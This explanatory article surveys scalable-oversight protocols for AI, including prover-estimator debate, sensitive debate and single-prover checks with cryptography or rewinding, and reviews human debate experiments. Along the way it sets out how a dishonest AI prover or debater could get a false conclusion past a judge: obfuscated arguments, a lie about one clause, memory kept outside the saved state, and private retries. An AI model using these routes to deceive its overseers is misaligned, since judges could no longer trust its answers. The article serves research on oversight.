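*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented a protocol in which one debater, Bob the estimator, only gives probabilities. The other, Alice the prover, answers the question, splits claims into subclaims and picks which subclaim to pursue.

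Before the first round, Alice answers "yes" or "no", and Bob gives the probability that "yes" is correct. A random draw turns his probability into a "yes" or a "no", and Alice gets a small reward if it matches her answer. Each round then works like this:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives the probability that the first subclaim is true, and a random draw decides whether to treat it as true. He then gives the probability of the second in light of that result, and so on through the list.
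4. The agreed rule, M_D, combines the drawn answers into a 1 (true) or a 0 (false) for the current claim. Alice gains or loses depending on how this compares with Bob's earlier probability.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and Bob's probability for it carries over to the next round.

The random draws save Bob a lot of work. Ten subclaims have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and to describe his beliefs fully, Bob would have to give a probability for each one. With the draws, he gives only ten numbers in each round, and the results are still correct on average.

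The judge takes part only at the leaf, to decide whether its content is correct. A copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies that content, so, as in cross-examination, Alice can't adapt it to the path the debate took.

### Catching Bob in a contradiction

Let p be Bob's earlier probability for the current claim and v the result of combining the drawn answers. Let a be 1 if Alice said that p was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she said it was about right. With k rounds still to come, Alice's reward is

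rᵏ × a × (v − p),

and Bob receives the negative of this. At the leaf, the judge's verdict takes the place of v.

Suppose Bob has given a claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice says this is too high and splits the claim into two subclaims that must both be true. Bob gives the first subclaim a 50% chance, and the second a 50% chance if the first is true. These answers imply a 25% chance for the original claim, which contradicts his 90%, and Alice gains 0.65 × rᵏ on average. If he had said 95% both times, the combined figure would have been about 90%, consistent with his original answer, and Alice would have gained nothing.

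Alice earns these rewards by predicting which way Bob's estimates are wrong, whether or not she can make the original claim look true. If she knows that one of her own subclaims is false and Bob gives it 90%, she can earn a reward by picking it and saying his estimate is too high.

The number r is small, so each round is worth much more than the one before. The protocol sets it to

r = ε(1 − ρ)/4,

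where ε is the size of error in Bob's estimates that the protocol tolerates, and ρ limits how much small errors in the subclaims may affect the conclusion. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1/2, r is 1/80. In a debate with two splits, the stakes are then as follows.

| Stage | Most that Alice can gain |
|---|---|
| Original answer | 1/512,000 |
| First split | 1/6,400 |
| Second split | 1/80 |
| Leaf | 1 |

The stakes grow each round so that Bob can't profit from lying early. Say the original claim is true and Bob gives it 40%. Alice correctly says that this is too low. Bob then gives the subclaims probabilities that imply 0%, so his estimate moves down instead of up and Alice loses money on a correct prediction. But his estimates are now even further from the truth, and she pursues the worst of them. Eventually either Bob has to contradict his earlier estimates by telling the truth, or the judge's verdict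 contradicts them at the leaf. The round where this happens is worth 80 times as much as the previous one, enough to cover everything Alice has lost.

### Ten subclaims, one of them false

Suppose Alice makes a false claim and splits it into ten leaves, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one leaf is false, and both debaters can only guess which. Under the older rules, Bob has a one in ten chance of winning.

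In prover-estimator debate, the opponent assigns 0% to the original claim and the conditional probabilities worked out above to the leaves. Exactly one of the answers drawn is then always "false", so M_D always outputs 0. This matches the 0% he gave the original claim, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison.

She now picks a leaf. To keep the sums simple, let the figure that carries over be the 90% that each leaf has when considered by itself. If Alice says this is too low and the leaf is true, she gains 0.1. If she happens to have picked the false leaf, she loses 0.9. On average she gets

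0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying "too high" also gives her an average of zero. She doesn't get the reward for her original answer either, because she said "yes" and a draw from Bob's 0% always comes out "no". She would have done better by answering correctly. Bob could treat the ten intervals in the factoring debate the same way, without finding a factor.

This works because Alice knows no more than Bob about where the false leaf is. If she knew it was the seventh, she could pick it, say "too high" and gain 0.9. So Bob's probabilities need to account for whatever Alice knows.

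### What the theorems guarantee

The protocol's two main guarantees are *completeness*, which means that an honest Alice can earn a good reward, and *soundness*, which means that an Alice who often answers wrongly can't. Let n be the length of the question in bits, and suppose the full argument would have about nᶜ steps. V is Alice's total reward and E[V] is its average.

Completeness requires that Alice can correctly answer every subclaim in the argument tree and that the argument is stable, in a sense defined below. If each condition holds for all but a fraction γ of questions, Alice has a strategy that earns

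E[V] ≥ (1 − ε)/n

on all but a fraction 2γ of them, however much computing power Bob has.

Soundness says that for every strategy Alice might use, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average reward over all questions to

E[V] ≤ Pr[Alice's answer is correct]/n + η.

Here η is a small number that Bob can shrink by doing more computation. If Alice is right about 60% of questions, she can earn at most slightly more than 0.6/n, while if she is nearly always right, she can earn close to 1/n.

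The gap between good and bad play is therefore on the order of 1/n, compared with 1/nᶜ if Bob picked subclaims at random. With n = 1,000 and c = 3, the gap is one in a thousand instead of one in a billion, so training would need roughly a thousand debates to get a useful signal, rather than a billion.

Another theorem describes where training should end up. It uses a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy, expecting the other to choose the best reply to it. If Alice commits first, and her argument meets the conditions on nearly all questions, she answers more than a fraction 1 − 4ε of them correctly. That is more than 96% for ε = 0.01, but the bound falls to 60% for ε = 0.1. To get close to this equilibrium, the protocol's designers recommend training Bob several times for each time Alice is trained, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her.

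They also point out that if no suitable arguments exist or Alice can't find them, her average reward will stay below a known threshold, so the people training her will know not to trust her answers.

### How Bob keeps up with Alice

Bob may be unable to work out which subclaims are true, so the soundness proof only requires his probabilities to be *indistinguishable* from the truth to Alice. Suppose Alice sees the ten subclaims with a set of answers, which are either the correct ones or a random draw from Bob's probabilities. If she can't tell which she is looking at more than a small margin δ better than by guessing, then she can't systematically predict his errors or gain much from them.

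The proof constructs such a Bob by repeated correction. He starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability. Whenever a test based on Alice's strategy can distinguish his answers from the correct ones, he shifts his probabilities in the direction the test indicates. For instance, if Alice behaves differently when the false subclaim is among the first three, he can use that to improve his estimates for those three. Each correction brings him closer to the truth, and after a limited number of them, no such test can distinguish his answers from the correct ones.

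Nobody could carry out this procedure, because every correction requires knowing the correct answers. It proves only that a good enough Bob exists and isn't too large. Finding him in training still requires a different method.

Even "not too large" needs care. The theorem bounds Bob's cost by a multiple of

q × 2^(2q) × n × d²/η²,

where he can consult Alice's strategy at every step of his computation. The factor 2^(2q) is there because the proof keeps track of a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of answers. With ten subclaims per split, it is about a million. With 20, it is about a trillion.

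The theorem treats the width q as fixed, so the factor 2^(2q) doesn't grow with the length of the question. But q is of the order of c × (8/ε)ᶜ, which is in the thousands for c = 2 and ε = 0.1, so 2^(2q) has thousands of digits. Also, η has to be smaller than about ε/n, or it would hide the gap between good and bad play. This makes Bob's computation grow roughly as n³, which is less work than writing out an argument of nᶜ steps only when c is greater than 3. A trained model might estimate well with far less computation, and whether Bob needs as much as this construction uses is an open question.

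### Why a correct argument may not be good enough

The completeness theorem needs the argument to be *(ε, ρ)-stable*. Start from the correct probabilities for the subclaims, which are all 0 or 1, and change each one by less than ε. The probability of the conclusion must then change by less than ρ × ε:

|Pr[M_D = 1 with the correct probabilities] − Pr[M_D = 1 with the changed ones]| < ρε.

The main theorem uses ρ = 1/2, so if Bob is off by up to ten percentage points on every subclaim, his errors may move the conclusion by at most five. The table shows what happens to three correct arguments if he assigns every true subclaim a probability of 90% instead of 100%.

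| Argument | Resulting probability of the conclusion |
|---|---|
| Ten subclaims, all needed | 35% |
| A majority of 99 papers, of which 50 support the claim | 0.5% |
| A majority of 99 papers, of which 66 support the claim | 99.98% |

Only the last argument is stable. An argument that needs all its subclaims fails the test even if it has only two, because lowering the probability of one by nine points lowers the probability of the conclusion by nine points. Every split in the million-step halving debate needs all its subclaims, and so does the engineer's argument against the perpetual motion machine.

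Bob can use an unstable argument to hide a large error. Suppose Alice's claim is true and needs 6,400 subclaims, all of them true. Bob gives the claim 37%. When Alice splits it, he gives each subclaim about 99.98%, which is consistent with 37% for the whole claim. His error was 63 points on the claim, but it is less than 0.02 points on any subclaim Alice can pick. If she splits that subclaim again, his error shrinks by a similar factor. The stakes rise only 80-fold each round while his error shrinks more than a thousandfold, so Alice can't gain much in any round for having been right. With ten subclaims per split, the stakes would rise faster than the error shrinks, and Alice could still come out ahead. But the debaters could often search a tree that narrow without such elaborate rules.

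With a stable argument, Bob can't spread his error this thinly. In the last round where he is wrong by more than ε about the current claim, he must be within ε of the truth on every subclaim, because Alice always pursues his worst estimate. Because the argument is stable, his new figure for the claim is then within ρε of the truth, so it differs from his old figure by at least ε − ρε. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1/2, Alice gains at least 0.05 of what the round is worth, and her losses in all earlier rounds total at most about 0.013 of it.

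Soundness doesn't depend on stability, because Bob can still keep Alice's reward low if she uses a delicate argument for a false answer. But an honest Alice may get no credit for a delicate argument, even if it is correct and complete.

The designers consider it reasonable to demand stability when people's judgements are fuzzy. They compare it to the sensitivity analysis in a meta-analysis, where researchers leave out each study in turn to see how much the overall conclusion changes. The requirement suits most papers quite well, but it suits mathematical proofs and software much less well, because a correct argument there needs every step and one wrong step can ruin the whole thing.

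### Adding evidence until the argument is stable

A delicate argument can become stable if each of its subclaims has several independent pieces of evidence. Suppose each of the ten subclaims that must all be true has seven pieces of evidence, any four of which would settle it. If Bob gives every piece a 90% probability, each subclaim still has a 99.7% chance of being true and the conclusion has a 97% chance, so the conclusion has moved by less than the permitted five percentage points.

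The mathematician John von Neumann used the same idea in 1956 to build reliable circuits out of unreliable parts. The protocol's designers apply it at every level of the tree. They prove that an argument can always be rebuilt in a stable form if each question to a human has enough independent supporting questions, each of which is answered correctly with high probability, whatever the answers to the others.

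An argument may need a lot of independent evidence, because the number of copies multiplies from one level to the next. If each of four levels takes a vote among five copies of the level below, every question at the bottom needs 5⁴ = 625 independent pieces of evidence. Extra evidence also adds subclaims to each split. The rebuilt argument in the example has 70 subclaims instead of ten, which raises the factor 2^(2q) in the bound on Bob's computation from about a million to about 10⁴².

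It is harder to know whether the evidence is independent. Suppose seven papers support a point but all use the same faulty dataset. A judge who asks about them one at a time may find no fault in any paper's reasoning, and won't discover that they would all be wrong together. The designers acknowledge that the protocol can't check independence by putting questions to people, and that someone has to know how the evidence came about or debate that separately.

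Wrongly assuming that evidence is independent does more harm than wrongly assuming that an argument is stable. An honest Alice isn't rewarded when an argument is unstable, but when evidence only looks independent, the debate may correctly establish that most of the papers support the point even though it is false.

Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes was very impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's mind about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split tasks recursively. She also thought it a bit misleading to say the protocol avoids obfuscation. The conditions for completeness support her view. They require an argument that can survive errors and an Alice who can answer every part of it, but the physics arguments that troubled Barnes and Christiano were long and needed almost every step, and the debaters often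 didn't know whether particular steps were true.

### A debate without estimates

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a later paper by Li and colleagues, handles the same class of stable problems with a protocol in which Bob doesn't estimate anything. In each round, he can either show that Alice's split is too sensitive to errors, which makes her lose at once, or pick a subclaim on which to continue. A human judge decides the leaf, and Alice wins if her answer to it is correct.

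The protocol measures sensitivity with a number from the study of query complexity called *fractional block sensitivity*. Write F for this number. To find it, give each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that every set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. F is the smallest total weight that makes this possible:

F = min Σ tᵢ, where Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over every set of subclaims whose errors would overturn the conclusion.

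Suppose a conclusion requires statement A and at least two of three studies to be right, and Alice says that all four are right. An error in A alone would overturn the conclusion, so A needs a weight of 1. Errors in any two studies would also overturn it, so each study needs a weight of 1/2. F is therefore 1 + 3 × 1/2 = 2.5.

Bob can use these weights to choose a subclaim at random, picking each with a probability proportional to its weight. In this example, he picks A 40% of the time and each study 20% of the time. If Alice's conclusion is false, her errors form a set that overturns it. That set has a weight of at least 1 out of a total of F, so Bob picks an error with a probability of at least 1/F. Here, his chance is at least 40%, even if he knows nothing about A or the studies.

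When two thirds of the papers in a large field are said to support a claim, F is 4. If there is actually no majority, at least a quarter of the supposed supporters must be wrong, so checking one at random will reveal an error at least a quarter of the time. With 50 supporters out of 99, one error is enough to overturn the majority, so F is 50. When a conclusion needs all of its q subclaims, F is q.

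With d levels of splitting, the chance that Bob leads the judge to a false leaf is at least

F⁻ᵈ.

With four levels and F = 4, a single debate has a one in 256 chance of exposing a false answer, so running about 1,180 debates would expose it 99% of the time. A full four-level tree with 99 subclaims per split would have about 96 million leaves.

This improves on prover-estimator debate in several ways. The guarantee holds for each question, while the earlier one holds only on average over many questions. Honesty is also a *dominant strategy*, the best choice whatever the other debater does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's strategy has to suit the particular Alice he faces, which Li and colleagues expect to make training less stable and harder to carry out. Bob's task is also simpler, at least when the rule for combining subclaims is simple, such as a majority vote. With a complicated rule,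 he might have to consider a very large number of sets of errors.

The protocol does require a more accurate judge. If leaf verdicts are always right, an honest Alice never loses, so a single loss proves she was wrong. But if the judge gets 1% of leaves wrong, an honest Alice will lose about 12 of the 1,180 debates. A dishonest Alice whose errors turn up once in 256 debates might lose only 16 or 17. Telling them apart would require knowing the judge's error rate quite precisely. Asking several people about each leaf would remove only their random errors.

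### What "instance-optimal" rules out

Li and colleagues call their protocol *instance-optimal*. Many results of this kind show only that no method can do better on the hardest questions. Theirs applies to each question separately. If the best available argument for a particular answer has sensitivity F at every level, then any method that learns about human judgement only by asking questions must ask about Fᵈ of them to settle that answer. More exactly, to be right with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it needs at least

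(1 − 2δ) × Fᵈ

questions. With F = 4, four levels and a 90% chance of being right, that is 205 questions.

In the proof, the judge sees the entire tree and has an honest Bob to help. Even so, if they ask too few questions, there will be some set of leaves that they are unlikely to check and whose answers, if changed, would make the conclusion false. After that change, the judge and Bob will probably see exactly what they would have seen if the conclusion were true. The proof assumes that every leaf is a different question, because if all the leaves were the same question, a single answer would settle them all.

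The protocol therefore doesn't relax the requirement for stability. A higher limit on F lets Alice use more delicate arguments but requires more debates. For arguments in which every subclaim matters, F equals q, and Fᵈ is the number of leaves in the whole tree. The protocol also doesn't help Alice if she knows the right answer but can't answer the subclaims, since she still has to answer each one correctly.

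It also casts some doubt on how much the probabilities contributed. Li and colleagues' protocol covers the same problems without Bob stating any probabilities, which suggests that both protocols work mostly because they restrict debate to stable arguments.

Li and colleagues see possible ways past the bound but have no protocol for any of them. The bound is based on treating human judgement as a black box that reveals only its answers. Some classical proof systems do much better by working with the internal description of a computation, but doing the same here would require reading the "code" of a person's judgement, which Li and colleagues find implausible. A weaker assumption about people might be enough to get past the bound.

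They also wonder whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which their random draw ignores. A code reviewer in Bob's role who knows where the bug is can go straight to it, and sample at random only when he has no idea where to look. The rules allow this because an honest Alice wins whichever subclaim he picks.

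## When can the judge pick parts at random?

If Bob doesn't know which subclaim is false and picks one at random, the judge could do the same without him. Then nobody would have to assume that Bob is honest or good at finding mistakes. Random selection works when a conclusion can be wrong only if many of its supporting answers are wrong.

Suppose Alice answers a large number of small questions, and a fraction ε of her answers are false. If the judge checks k answers at random, the chance of finding at least one false answer is

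1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

If 5% of the answers are false, the chance that 59 random checks all miss them is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. So the judge finds a false answer about 95% of the time, whether Alice gave ten thousand answers or ten billion.

| Share of answers that are false | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The judge needs roughly 3/ε checks, so the method fails when false answers are rare. If only one of a million answers is false, 59 checks find it about once in 17,000 attempts. To find it 95% of the time, the judge would have to check 950,000 answers.

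If a false conclusion would require at least 5% of the answers to be false, it would pass 59 random checks less than 5% of the time. This doesn't make a conclusion that passes 95% likely to be true, because that probability also depends on how often Alice's conclusions are false. If half of them are false, about one in 20 of those that pass will be false. If 95% are false, nearly half of those that pass will be.

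### What makes a computation robust

The theory describes the task as an *oracle computation*. A computer follows fixed instructions, some of which require it to ask an oracle a question. The oracle is a black box, such as a person's judgement or a database. The computation is *ε-robust* if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the result.

In the earlier vote among 99 papers, a majority of 66 is robust to errors in about 16% of the answers, while a majority of 50 isn't robust at all. A robust result holds even if a few answers are completely wrong. Stability, in prover-estimator debate, instead limits how much the result can change when all the probabilities have small errors.

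Robustness is harder to achieve when later questions depend on earlier answers. For example, investigators of a factory fire might first ask whether the cause was electrical or chemical, and then ask 999 questions about that cause alone. If the first answer is wrong, the other 999 may be correct but concern the wrong cause. The whole report could then be wrong, even though only one answer in a thousand is wrong under the definition that Guan and colleagues use.

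A computation can also be robust for some inputs and not others. A majority vote is robust unless it is close, but the judge may not know how close it is. If 50.1% of the true answers are "no", Alice can produce a false majority by changing about 0.1% of them, and a small sample will almost certainly miss the changes. The judge could guard against this by accepting a majority only if at least 60% of Alice's answers are "yes". A false majority would then require at least 10% of her answers to be false, and 29 checks would find one 95% of the time. But an honest Alice could no longer prove a true majority of 55%.

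### One prover instead of two debaters

Checking a sample is useful only if Alice has fixed all her answers beforehand. Otherwise she can tell the truth about whatever the judge checks and lie about the rest. Someone also has to confirm that her answers, taken together, lead to her conclusion.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show how to do both with a single AI system, the *prover*. They want to avoid assuming that two AI systems are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. A *verifier* checks the prover's claim and puts only a few questions to the oracle. The verifier can be a computer program that consults a human judge. Their most economical protocol for robust computations works like this:

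1. Alice carries out the computation and sends a short hash of all her questions and answers, much as the parties in a blockchain dispute do with a program's memory.
2. She gives a cryptographic proof that the answers behind the hash lead to her conclusion. The verifier can check this without reading them all.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε positions at random, and Alice reveals the question and answer at each, with data showing that they fit the hash.
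4. The verifier puts those questions to the oracle and rejects the conclusion if any answer differs from Alice's.

For ε = 5%, this takes 40 questions. If more than 5% of Alice's answers are false, the chance that all 40 checks miss them is at most 13%, and repeating the protocol reduces that chance. The guarantee assumes that Alice can't break the cryptography. Chen, Kalai and Xi also have a version without that assumption, but it requires more work. The number of questions to the oracle grows with the number of stages at which questions depend on earlier answers, and the verifier's other work grows with the size and depth of the computation.

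Another of their protocols doesn't require robustness and needs only one question to the oracle. It applies when a low-degree polynomial can describe the oracle. Alice's questions and answers then also form polynomials. Two different low-degree polynomials can agree at only a few points, so if she has lied anywhere, her answers will almost certainly be wrong at a random point. A database can be extended into such a polynomial, but the random point usually isn't one of the original questions. It's hard to see how a person's answers could be extended this way, because a person can't answer at a point halfway between two questions.

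Some restriction is unavoidable with a single prover. Suppose the conclusion is whether a million unpredictable answers include an odd or even number of "yes" answers. One wrong answer reverses the conclusion, and the correct answers give no clue about where it is. *How to Avoid Debate* cites a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient single-prover method works for every oracle computation. Debate can handle this example because an honest Bob can point to the wrong answer.

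### Restoring the prover's state

Guan and colleagues replace the cryptography with the ability to save an AI system's state and restore it later. They call this a *rewindable interactive proof*. As in cross-examination, the restored system can't adapt its answer to anything that happened after the save.

Alice first carries out the whole computation and fixes a record of it, including her claimed answer to every question for the oracle. She doesn't send the record, which could be enormous. Her program encodes it so that any two different records differ in many places, which means a single faulty step can't hide in one small spot. The verifier then does the following:

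1. It saves Alice's state.
2. It asks for one symbol of the encoded record, restores her to the saved state, asks for another, and so on. She never knows what else it has asked, so her replies must come from one fixed text.
3. From a small number of symbols, it checks that the record is close to a valid one in which every step follows and the last step gives her conclusion.
4. It picks about 1.8/ε of her claimed answers at random, recovers each question and answer from the record with her help, and compares the answers with the oracle's.

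The third step shows only that the conclusion follows from Alice's answers, so she could still have lied about what the oracle would say. But if the computation is ε-robust and her conclusion is false, more than a fraction ε of those answers must be false, so the fourth step is likely to find one.

For ε = 5%, the fourth step takes 36 questions and misses the false answers at most one time in six. Counting the other possible errors, a false conclusion gets through at most one time in three. Seven runs take 252 questions and reduce this to at most one time in 2,187, and a true conclusion still always passes.

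The theorem compares these costs with the size of the computation. Let n be the number of bits in the input, m the number in the output, and S the number of gates in the circuit that carries out the instructions. Ignoring logarithmic factors:

- The verifier puts about 1/ε questions to the oracle and does about n + m + 1/ε further work.
- An honest prover does about n + m + S + 1/ε work, which is not much more than carrying out the computation.
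- The two exchange about 1/ε bits in total, over a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of n + m + S.
- The verifier must first process the whole circuit, which takes about n + m + S steps but has to happen only once per circuit.

Processing the circuit is worthwhile if the verifier uses the same circuit for many inputs. For a one-off question, it could take as much computing as running the circuit.

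The guarantee holds against a cheating prover with unlimited computing power, but not against one that stores information outside the saved state. The saved state must also include the source of any random choices. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it could give a different answer each time if only its text is restored.

When the oracle is a person, most of the reduction in work comes from robustness and sampling. If the rest of the computation is small, Alice can write all her answers in a file she can't change later, a trusted computer can work out the conclusion from them, and the judge can check a random sample of the answers. This doesn't require cryptography or rewinding, which become useful when the computer's part takes too much computation to repeat.

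### Testing it on handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Their oracle was a small classifier that takes only six nonzero pixels of an image and outputs whether they look like a given digit. It recognises the right digit in 59.4% of random six-pixel views. The computation runs the oracle on many random views of one image and returns whether more than half of them look like the digit.

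The experiment used 50 images and computations of between 2⁸ (256) and 2²⁶ (about 67 million) views. At every size, the median computation was robust to errors in 30% to 32% of the answers. The verifier asked the oracle a median of 74 to 80 questions, and about 76 at most sizes. Evaluating the largest computation directly would take about 67 million. If a computation is robust to errors in 31% of the answers, 77 random checks would miss every false answer less than once in two trillion attempts. The full protocol would accept a false result less than once in a trillion attempts.

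| Views | Verifier's questions to the oracle | Verifier's time, compared with direct evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 times as long |
| About 1 million | 76 | 4 times as long |
| About 17 million | 78 | 0.39 times as long |
| About 67 million | 80 | 0.12 times as long |

The verifier becomes faster than direct evaluation at around seven million views. This comparison puts the protocol at a disadvantage because the researchers had computed the classifier's answers in advance, and looking one up takes almost no time. If each answer required a person or a large model, the protocol would save time on much smaller computations. For the larger computations, the prover still does about 60 times as much work as direct evaluation requires.

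A second experiment, without an oracle, measured how much time rewinding saves compared with cryptography. Flock, a fast proof system, proves that a computer has correctly calculated many hashes. Replacing its cryptographic commitments with rewinding made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. In the largest case, the prover's time fell from 19.8 to 10.6 seconds. Part of the speedup came from allowing a larger chance of error, which is tolerable because a rewound prover gets only one attempt and the verifier sees it. With Flock's usual method, a prover can privately retry until it gets lucky.

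The digit experiment is a weak test of whether the method would help people judge arguments. The researchers chose images for which the 256-view computation gave the right digit and would still have done so with an eighth of the answers wrong. They acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover by asking the oracle about roughly as many random views. The protocol is needed when the computation does more with the answers than count them, or uses them to choose later questions.

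Arguments in English are also much less tidy. A sentence's meaning can depend on where it appears, whereas six pixels mean the same thing anywhere. A person may give different answers to the same question, which the classifier never does. Someone also has to write down the rule for getting from the answers to the conclusion. *How to Avoid Debate* leaves open what to do when nobody can describe the computation, as happens when people train an AI system to do something they don't know how to do themselves.

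### What replaces the honest opponent

The closest debate method for comparison is doubly-efficient debate, where Alice also writes out a complete record and Bob points to one step.

| | Debate over a complete record | Random checks with a rewound prover |
|---|---|---|
| Questions for the judge | At most one | About 1.8/ε per run |
| Main assumption about the AI systems | One debater is truthful and can find a false step | The prover has no memory outside its saved state |
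| Assumption about the argument | The judge can check each step | The same, and no small share of wrong answers can change the conclusion |
| How a false conclusion could pass | Bob points to a true step | The few false answers are not in the sample |

The assumption about memory seems easier to verify than the one about honesty. A company can control what an AI system stores and which files it can read, but it can't directly check whether the system will expose a lie. Robustness is harder to confirm. The researchers could calculate it for the digits because they had all the oracle's answers, but a judge who had all those answers wouldn't need the protocol.

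Random checks also avoid the problem of obfuscated arguments, but only by excluding the arguments in which it occurs. If eight false leaves among a million can overturn an argument's conclusion, the argument is excluded because its conclusion isn't robust.

An honest Alice has to predict the judge's answers very accurately. If she gets 1% of them wrong, 59 checks will find at least one mismatch 45% of the time, so a verifier who allows no mismatches will reject her that often. With simple sampling, the judge could check 300 answers and allow up to eight mismatches. The honest Alice would then fail less than 1% of the time, and an Alice who gave 5% false answers would pass about 3% of the time.

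The judge's own errors reduce the margin further. Suppose the questions are fixed, a false conclusion requires more than 5% of the answers to be false, and the judge is wrong about 2% of them. The judge may accept Alice's false answers to that 2%, which leaves only a further 3% that the judge can be relied on to catch. Checking one of those with 95% probability takes 99 checks instead of 59. If a shared false belief affects more than 5% of the questions, Alice can agree with the judge on every question and still reach a false conclusion. UK AISI's suggestion of letting Bob overrule some of the judge's answers has no direct equivalent in this setup, which doesn't include Bob.

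### A meta-analysis and a contract

A large meta-analysis is a good candidate for random checks. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses the example of a review on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The reviewer has to find the relevant studies, exclude any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. If there are hundreds of studies of similar size and the overall effect is clear, misjudging a few of them shouldn't change the conclusion.

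But some decisions in the review matter much more than others. A bad search could miss half the literature, and a very large study could outweigh fifty small ones. The judge should always check these important decisions directly and sample only the routine ones about individual studies. Li and colleagues' debate protocol similarly uses weights to make the most important answers more likely to come up.

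A contract is a much worse candidate for random checking, although *How to Avoid Debate* uses one to explain why people need to use human judgement sparingly. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and one lets the other side cancel without paying. Checking 59 clauses at random finds it only 6% of the time. A competent lawyer on the other side could point to it at once. Guan and colleagues give the example of an AI system that reads hundreds of pages of company records to decide which laws the company has broken. Random checks may miss the evidence there too, since a single email can prove a violation.

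Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people each question and taking the majority answer, could make many tasks robust. This helps with occasional mistakes, but not with a lie about one clause. If five people judge each of the 1,000 clauses, Alice has to misreport three of the 5,000 answers to hide the bad clause. That is 0.06% of the answers, compared with 0.1% when one person judges each clause, so the lie is even harder to find by random checks.

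## What have experiments found?

The arguments for these selection rules rest mostly on theorems and invented examples. Experiments can test them, but if judges do better with debate than without it, the reason may have nothing to do with how anyone chose a subclaim. The judges may simply have benefited from a second opinion. There are three separate questions here, and each needs its own comparison:

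- *Does splitting help?* One group of judges sees an argument whole, and another sees the same argument in parts.
- *Does the selection rule matter?* Every judge works from the same split, and only the method of choosing a part changes.
- *Does debate help?* Some judges hear two opponents, and others hear one speaker or nobody.

Many experiments have compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. This comparison tests only whether debate helps.

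### Experts arguing about physics

OpenAI's programme of 2019 and 2020 used people in every role. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need a careful grasp of the concepts but little calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. (It stays the same, ignoring the tiny weight of the air.) The debaters understood the physics well, unlike the judges. The researchers had also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read in full, but preferred physics because the debaters had to use concepts that confused the judge.

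The researchers first planned a conventional experiment. Crowd workers would read many debates, and the researchers would compare their accuracy with two baselines: the workers' answers before reading anything, and their answers after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. The researchers gave up this plan when debates proved unreliable even with attentive judges.

The researchers wanted more than a modest improvement over the baselines. They wanted more than 90% accuracy within ten minutes, and they wanted everyone involved to feel that the dishonest side was at a fundamental disadvantage. This high standard also made the work faster, because they didn't need hundreds of verdicts to notice that a dishonest expert had found a way around the rules, and could change the rules and try again.

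Workers recruited through the website Positly gave poor verdicts, partly because they were inattentive or reasoned badly. Barnes and Christiano describe a screening test that admitted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. The physics condition kept out people who might have solved the debate problems without help.

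Barnes and Christiano give no accuracy figures for these debates. They describe how dishonest debaters won, ending with the obfuscated arguments they could construct for every physics problem they studied. They considered this a serious failure because they wanted rules that would hold up against the most devious strategy anyone could think of. They thought machine-learning experiments or theory would be better for studying the alternatives than more debates between people.

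The programme was a search for better rules, so it provides little evidence about any single rule. The researchers introduced splitting along with other changes, such as having both sides present a case and letting debaters question earlier copies of each other. Even if the later debates went better, it would be hard to tell which change was responsible. The researchers also changed the selection rule but report no measurements comparing the versions.

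### Stories the judge hasn't read

Experimenters can easily create a gap in knowledge by giving the debaters a text that the judge hasn't read. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a long passage to write convincing explanations for one correct and one incorrect answer. The explanations didn't help judges who hadn't read the whole passage. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they added a round of counterarguments, and judges still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

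These studies tested whether debate helps, without any splitting or selection. The judges read fixed texts, so they couldn't ask about whatever confused them.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Julian Michael, Salsabila Mahdi, David Rein and colleagues, reports a better result from a much more intensive effort. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice dataset about stories that take roughly 20 to 45 minutes to read. The debaters had the whole story, while the judge saw only the excerpts they quoted. The judge could also question the debaters during the debate. Samuel Bowman, who worked on the project, explains in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that many of the participants came from New York University's competitive debating team and spent several hours a week on the project for several months.

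| Who argued | Judges' accuracy with two debaters | Judges' accuracy with one consultant |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| AI models | 78% | 80% |

A judge guessing at random would be right half the time. With human speakers, debate's ten-point advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.04), so a gap that large would be fairly unlikely if debate made no difference. The researchers found no significant difference with AI speakers.

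The AI result may partly reflect how much worse the AI consultants were than humans at arguing for a wrong answer. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. An opponent can't add much if the judge already sees through the lie, so experiments with weak debaters are hard to interpret, whether or not their results favour debate.

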